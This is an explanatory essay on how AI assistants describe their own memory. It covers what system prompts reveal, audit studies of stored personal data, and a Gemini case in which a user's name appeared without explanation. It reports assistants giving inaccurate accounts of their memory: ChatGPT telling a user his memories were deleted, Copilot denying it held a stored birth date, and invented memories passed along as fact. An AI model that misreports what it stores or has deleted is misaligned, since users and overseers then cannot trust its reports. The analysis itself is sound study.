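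The assistant ends its list with "That is everything." If the product has left a stored note out of the prompt, nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing, so the model is as likely to write this sentence as it would be with every note supplied. The sentence is therefore not evidence that the list is complete, just as ChatGPT's reply that it didn't recall seeing past threads is not evidence if the model would have written it either way.

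If the note about Portuguese had instead been in the prompt and the model had skipped it, a second look could reveal the omission. The confirmation would then be useful if models caught such omissions often enough, but none of these studies measured how often they do. Even a reliable confirmation would show only that no entries were missing, because Anthropic's prompt includes a question about whether any entries remain but none about whether any are unsupported.

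If the user pastes the list into Claude and Claude saves all six entries, the two invented ones become stored memories. If she then asks Claude what it has learned about her, it can list its stored memories with perfect precision and recall, including two facts she never told either assistant.

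## What a model can infer about its memory from its prompt

An assistant can't confirm that its list of memories is complete, but it may be able to infer narrower facts from its prompt. For example, if the prompt includes a tool for writing memories, the assistant can tell a user that the product saves notes. Companies insert different text about memory into the prompt, and some insert none when a user turns the feature off.

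### Five prompts compared

A model might infer four things from its prompt: whether a memory exists, what it contains, which operations (such as saving or searching) are available, and what the company retains. The last column gives a reply that would be a false denial.

| What the prompt contains | Existence | Content | Operations | Retention | A false denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about memory | Unknown | Unknown | None available in this chat | Unknown | "This product can't remember past chats," if it can |
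| A write tool and an empty memory block | The product has a memory, and saving is on | No saved notes reached this chat | The model can request a save, and the tool's reply is its only evidence of the result | Unknown | "I can't save anything for later chats" |
| An off-notice | The product has a memory that is off or unavailable here | Unknown, since old notes may remain | No saving | Unknown | "This product has no memory feature" |
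| Search tools with nothing loaded | Past chats are searchable | Unknown until a search runs | Searching, but not saving | Any old chats that a search finds | "I have no way to look up earlier chats" |
| A memory block with a rule against using it | The product has a memory | At least the facts in the block | Whatever the tools and rules allow | Probably a stored copy of those facts | "I know nothing about you" |

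The prompt for Grok, xAI's assistant, omits memory when the feature is off. xAI published its prompt templates in May 2025, and a Chinese-language post, *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), includes the English originals. When memory is on, the software adds a passage to Grok 3's prompt that begins "You have memory", and when it is off, the software adds nothing in that place. The leaked *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), dated May 4, has no such passage. Willison has pointed out that xAI updated its published prompts by hand, so they may not match the live ones.

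A prompt like this doesn't show whether the user switched memory off or the product never had it, so Grok's answer has to come from what it learned in training. That may favor the stock denial of having memory, although the WildChat models that O'Brien and colleagues studied didn't always give it.

When memory is on, Grok's prompt instructs it to assume that every chat goes into memory, to explain how users can delete chats themselves, and never to confirm that it has changed or forgotten a memory. The template lists no tool for editing memory, so any such confirmation would be false. A similar rule might have stopped ChatGPT from telling the LessWrong author that his memories were gone.

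#### A write tool and an empty block

*ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (Zei33, 2026) reproduces a prompt extracted from ChatGPT that describes the bio tool and adds that users know the feature as "memory". That sentence lets the model connect a user's question about memory with the tool. If the memory block is empty, the model can infer only that no saved notes reached it. The user may be new, may have cleared the list, or may have lost notes in a fault like the one in November 2025.

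A model's prompt can contain information about a user even when its list of saved notes is empty. In *What does ChatGPT know about you?*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, users asked ChatGPT what "user knowledge memories" it had. One of them, skybrian, had no saved memories in settings but got ten accurate items about projects and interests. With chat history off, ChatGPT said it had nothing. It told another user, JCPhoenix, that it had "only one stored piece of user memory", a preferred name and role entered in settings. When pressed, it described the user's questions about network configuration and their request for a picture of a hacker in a "cyber fursuit". Its first answer may have been true of one section of the prompt, but the user had asked about all of it.

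#### An off-notice

ChatGPT's prompt mentions memory even when the feature is off. God of Prompt's *ChatGPT System Prompt* (2025), posted by a seller of AI prompts, is a copy of an extracted prompt dated August 24, 2025. It includes the notice "The `bio` tool is disabled. Do not send any messages to it." The notice also instructs the model to direct users who want something remembered to the memory settings. The page *System Prompt of ChatGPT* has the same wording in a prompt from October 3, 2024. Neither copy is official, but the model is unlikely to have invented identical text ten months apart.

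The notice in the prompt covers the memory tool but not the saved notes, which OpenAI keeps. A model can therefore safely conclude that memory is off, but not that nothing is stored. A Tildes user with memory disabled got the reply "None. Memory is off. I can only use what's in this chat." That was a reasonable description of the prompt, but "None" could have been false if OpenAI's servers still held saved notes. ChatGPT added that with memory on, it could retain "facts you choose to store", although it saves most notes without being asked.

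A notice that memory is off could also be wrong. GPT-5 told the forum user to turn on memory that was already on, possibly because Developer Mode had caused the software to insert this notice. If so, GPT-5 followed its instructions correctly but still misinformed the user.

#### Search tools

A search tool in the prompt is good evidence that the product can look through old chats, but not that any exist. A new user and a user with 500 conversations could have the same prompt. The model can tell them apart only by searching, and the search finds only chats that the tool covers.

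#### A block with a rule

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a paper on whether language models need a private working memory, includes a prompt for Mem0, one of the memory systems that HaluMem tested. The prompt describes the stored memories as read-only and lets the model use them but not restate or list them. A model with this prompt could truthfully say "I can't list what I have here," but "I have no memories of you" and "I've deleted that" would both be false.

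Google's rules for Gemini, as users extracted them, go further and forbid any use of some stored facts. The model still receives those facts, and a rule against using memories is itself evidence that the product has them. A false denial of memory is therefore harder to excuse here than with any of the other prompts.

Developers can also correct the model's assumptions directly. The prompt in the research system *AUGUSTUS* (2025) tells the model that older AI models "had no concept of persistent memory", that newer ones, including itself, do, and that one part of its memory, the core memory, is always in the prompt. A model told this could truthfully claim to have listed its whole core memory. ChatGPT's extracted prompts don't give it enough information to make the same claim about everything OpenAI stores. But a prompt can also contain false statements, such as this one's description of the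 ability to edit memory as "a key part of what makes you a sentient person".

### How much silence tells the model

Suppose that a model's prompt has no memory block. The following numbers are invented. Memory is on in half of all chats. When it is on, a memory block appears 80% of the time, and when it is off, a block never appears. In 100 chats, that gives:

| | Memory block | No memory block | Total |
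|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Memory off | 0 | 50 | 50 |

There are 60 chats with no block, and memory is on in 10 of them. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

```
P(on | no block) = P(no block | on) × P(on) / P(no block)
                 = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.5)
                 = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 17%
```

If the model said "memory is off" in all 60 chats, it would be right in 50 of them, while "I can't see any stored memories in this chat" would be true in all 60.

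Now suppose the product adds an off-notice to all 50 chats with memory off. The only chats left with neither a notice nor a block are the 10 with memory on. From the missing notice, the model can infer that memory is on, although its prompt contains no memories.

This conclusion depends heavily on the product's habits:

| Memory is on in | Chats with memory off that have an off-notice | Chance that memory is on, given no block and no notice |
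|---|---|---|
| 50% of chats | None | 17% |
| 50% of chats | 90% | 67% |
| 50% of chats | All | 100% |
| 90% of chats | None | 64% |

The last row is probably closer to products where memory is on by default. In those products, a missing block is more likely to mean that the user has no stored facts yet, or that the software left them out, than that the user switched the feature off.

A real model has none of these percentages in its prompt. It also can't draw a conclusion from a missing notice unless it has learned that the product uses notices. Companies could avoid the problem by always including a line about the current state of memory, such as "Memory is on. No notes are stored yet." This would also help new users, for whom a missing notice is most misleading.

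### Experiments with memory and prompts

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only the information about memory in a prompt and then measured how the model describes its own memory, though several studies come close.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people, gave each about 83 personal attributes with rare but plausible values, and revealed these attributes to the assistants during ordinary tasks. They then questioned the assistants with all memory on, with the chat history deleted, and with the stored memory deleted as well. They ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts. A language model graded the answers and matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

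The table shows the share of attributes that each source revealed at least once after the researchers deleted the chat history but kept the stored memory. The last column combines the visible share with the gap that the paper reports.

| Assistant | Memory visible in settings | "What do you remember about me?" | A separate question about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
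| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

ChatGPT's answers to general questions revealed less than half of what its answers to specific questions did. Claude's settings page revealed as many attributes as its answers to specific questions, but Claude's answers to general questions revealed only about a quarter as many. A short answer to a broad question can leave out facts without being false if it isn't presented as complete.

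Copilot also contradicted itself. It denied having the user's birth date when the researchers asked for it directly, but disclosed it in response to a less direct message. The birth date was available to the product, but Copilot's software may add to the model's prompt only the memories that seem relevant to each message. If it left out the birth date the first time, the denial was accurate for that prompt. Jarin and colleagues worked through the websites and couldn't see the prompts, so they couldn't tell whether the denial was false.

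The same question could produce different answers. ChatGPT gave the planted value in 35% of its answers to specific questions, but the share of attributes it revealed at least once was about twice as high. It therefore revealed some facts in only some runs, or for only one of the two invented people, so a single denial is weak evidence that a fact isn't stored. The researchers also collected their data while OpenAI and Anthropic were both changing their memory designs.

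Another experiment did control the prompt, but it tested identity instead of memory. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates Paul, an AI agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software inserted a description of Paul when it started a session but not when it resumed one, so the model could still read messages it had written as Paul but not the text that told it to be Paul. The paper describes the resulting failure as "The persona evaporates; the memory of having been the persona remains." The researchers varied whether the description appeared on every turn and how many automatic check-in messages followed, then sorted the agent's self-descriptions, which ranged from "I'm Paul" to "I'm Claude". An assistant's description of its memory could change in the same way if the software supplied a memory block, or a notice that memory is off, only at the start of a chat.

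Other studies changed the memory block but measured something else. Pulipaka and colleagues gave five models the same 200 questions with and without stored beliefs that might lead them to agree with the user. The failure rate fell sharply without the memories but still averaged about 30%. The grading may explain some of the remaining failures, because the judge could read the stored beliefs in both conditions and may have marked an answer as agreeing with a belief the model never received. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) added a warning after the memory block that the memories might be the speaker's opinions or misconceptions, and also tested whether the model gave in to them. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot told people either that it would remember the conversation or that it wouldn't. The researchers scripted both lines and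 studied how people reacted.

A test of the five prompts would have to count invented memories and false denials separately, because a change that reduces one may increase the other. Chen and colleagues already do this in HaluMem for questions about stored facts. They count a made-up fact as a "hallucination" and, when the fact is in the store, "can't remember" as an "omission".

### What no prompt reveals by itself

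Some facts about memory never reach the model unless the product puts them in the prompt:

- **Server logs.** The company may keep a conversation for days or years, and the model's prompt is the same either way.
- **Training.** A user's setting for whether the company can train on their chats doesn't normally appear in the prompt.
- **Deletions.** A tool can report success, but the model can't inspect the database, the backups or the summaries that other software made from the same fact.
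- **Other chats.** The prompt describes the current conversation. It doesn't show whether memory was on yesterday or whether another open chat is temporary.

The audit by Jarin and colleagues shows why deletion is particularly hard for a model to confirm. The researchers deleted both the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute again. ChatGPT still gave the planted value in 26.7% of its answers, Copilot in 23.8%, Claude in 0.6%, and Gemini in none. Some matches could be guesses, since a relationship status is easier to guess than a phone number. The wait was also much shorter than the 30 days OpenAI allows for some deletions. In either case, ChatGPT could not have established that "I've deleted everything" was true.

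### The same model in an app and through a developer interface

Companies also sell access to their models through an API, a developer interface that lets other people's programs send text to a model and get a reply. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's software adds the memory block and the write tool. In a basic API call, the model receives what the developer's program sends, which usually has to include even the earlier messages of the same conversation. Jarin and colleagues automated a web browser for their audit because the companies' APIs didn't include the apps' long-term memory.

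Lin argues that people should judge the deployed system, including its tools and memory layers, instead of the model alone. The same applies to what a model says about itself. These are reasonable answers for one model in two settings:

| The user's request | In an app with a memory block and a write tool | Through an API that supplies only the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you remember me?" | "Yes, I have some stored notes about you." | "I have nothing about you from outside this conversation." |
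| "Remember that I'm vegetarian." | Call the tool, then confirm if it succeeds | "I can use that here. Whether it carries over depends on the app you're using." |
| "How do I turn memory off?" | Directions to the app's settings | "The maker of the app can tell you whether it has a memory." |
| "Do you keep my data?" | A link to the company's policy and the user's settings | "That depends on the app as well as the company that runs the model." |

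If a company trains its model to say "I have memory, and you can manage it in settings," the answer will be wrong for most API users, while training it to say "I have no memory" will make it wrong in the company's own app when memory is on. A model could learn to answer according to its prompt, but a developer's app may have a memory feature even when the current prompt shows no sign of it, because the developer can store notes in a separate system and add them only to some messages.

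Program settings can also make a model forget things within a single conversation. If a developer's program drops old messages to save money, the model may deny that a user mentioned a name twenty minutes earlier, even though the user can still scroll up and read it.

### A name in a supposedly clean session

*Gemini API Privacy Concern*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a model producing a fact it apparently shouldn't have had. The poster was using Gemini 2.5 Pro through Lobe-Chat, a chat program that connects to models over their APIs, when Gemini included the poster's English name in a reply. The session was new and had no system prompt, and the poster had checked the conversation of about 7,000 tokens by hand without finding the name.

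The poster also noticed that Gemini had used extended thinking for every earlier reply but not for the one with the name. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the poster had set the "thinking budget" to -1, which lets Gemini adjust how much thinking it does before each reply. A reply with no thinking isn't unusual under that setting.

The post contains no copy of the request that Lobe-Chat sent to Google, and it doesn't establish how common the name is. Several explanations don't require a hidden memory at Google:

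| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Lobe-Chat added the name, perhaps from a user profile or another session | Save the exact request that Lobe-Chat sends, and compare it with the visible conversation |
| The name was in the conversation in a less obvious form, such as a file path, an email address or a link | Search the saved request for parts of the name and other spellings |
| Gemini picked a common name and happened to be right | Send the same request many times and count the names that appear |
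| Gemini recognized text or code that the user had published under that name | Remove identifying details one at a time and repeat the request from someone else's account |

Coincidence is easy to underestimate because people who see the wrong name in a reply have little reason to report a privacy leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model adds an unexplained name to one reply in 1,000 and that the name matches the user's one time in 50. One reply in 50,000 would then contain the right name by chance, which is 200 replies a day if the model writes ten million.

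The hidden-memory explanation needs a different test. Someone could register two developer accounts under rare invented names, like the planted values in *FORGETMENOT*, and send the same request from both directly to Google, without Lobe-Chat. If each account got its own invented name back, the name would almost certainly have come from information tied to the account, because the model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance.

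Failing to reproduce the result would be less conclusive, because the poster reported it only once. If 300 identical requests produced no name, the chance of that request producing one would probably be below 1%, since at 1% a name would appear at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time. A much rarer fault could still exist.

Asking Gemini where the name came from would help only if the name was in the request, in which case the model might be able to point to it. The reply in the forum thread recommended Google's documentation on data use, which covers what Google does with data from its API. Finding the source of the name would require looking at the request.
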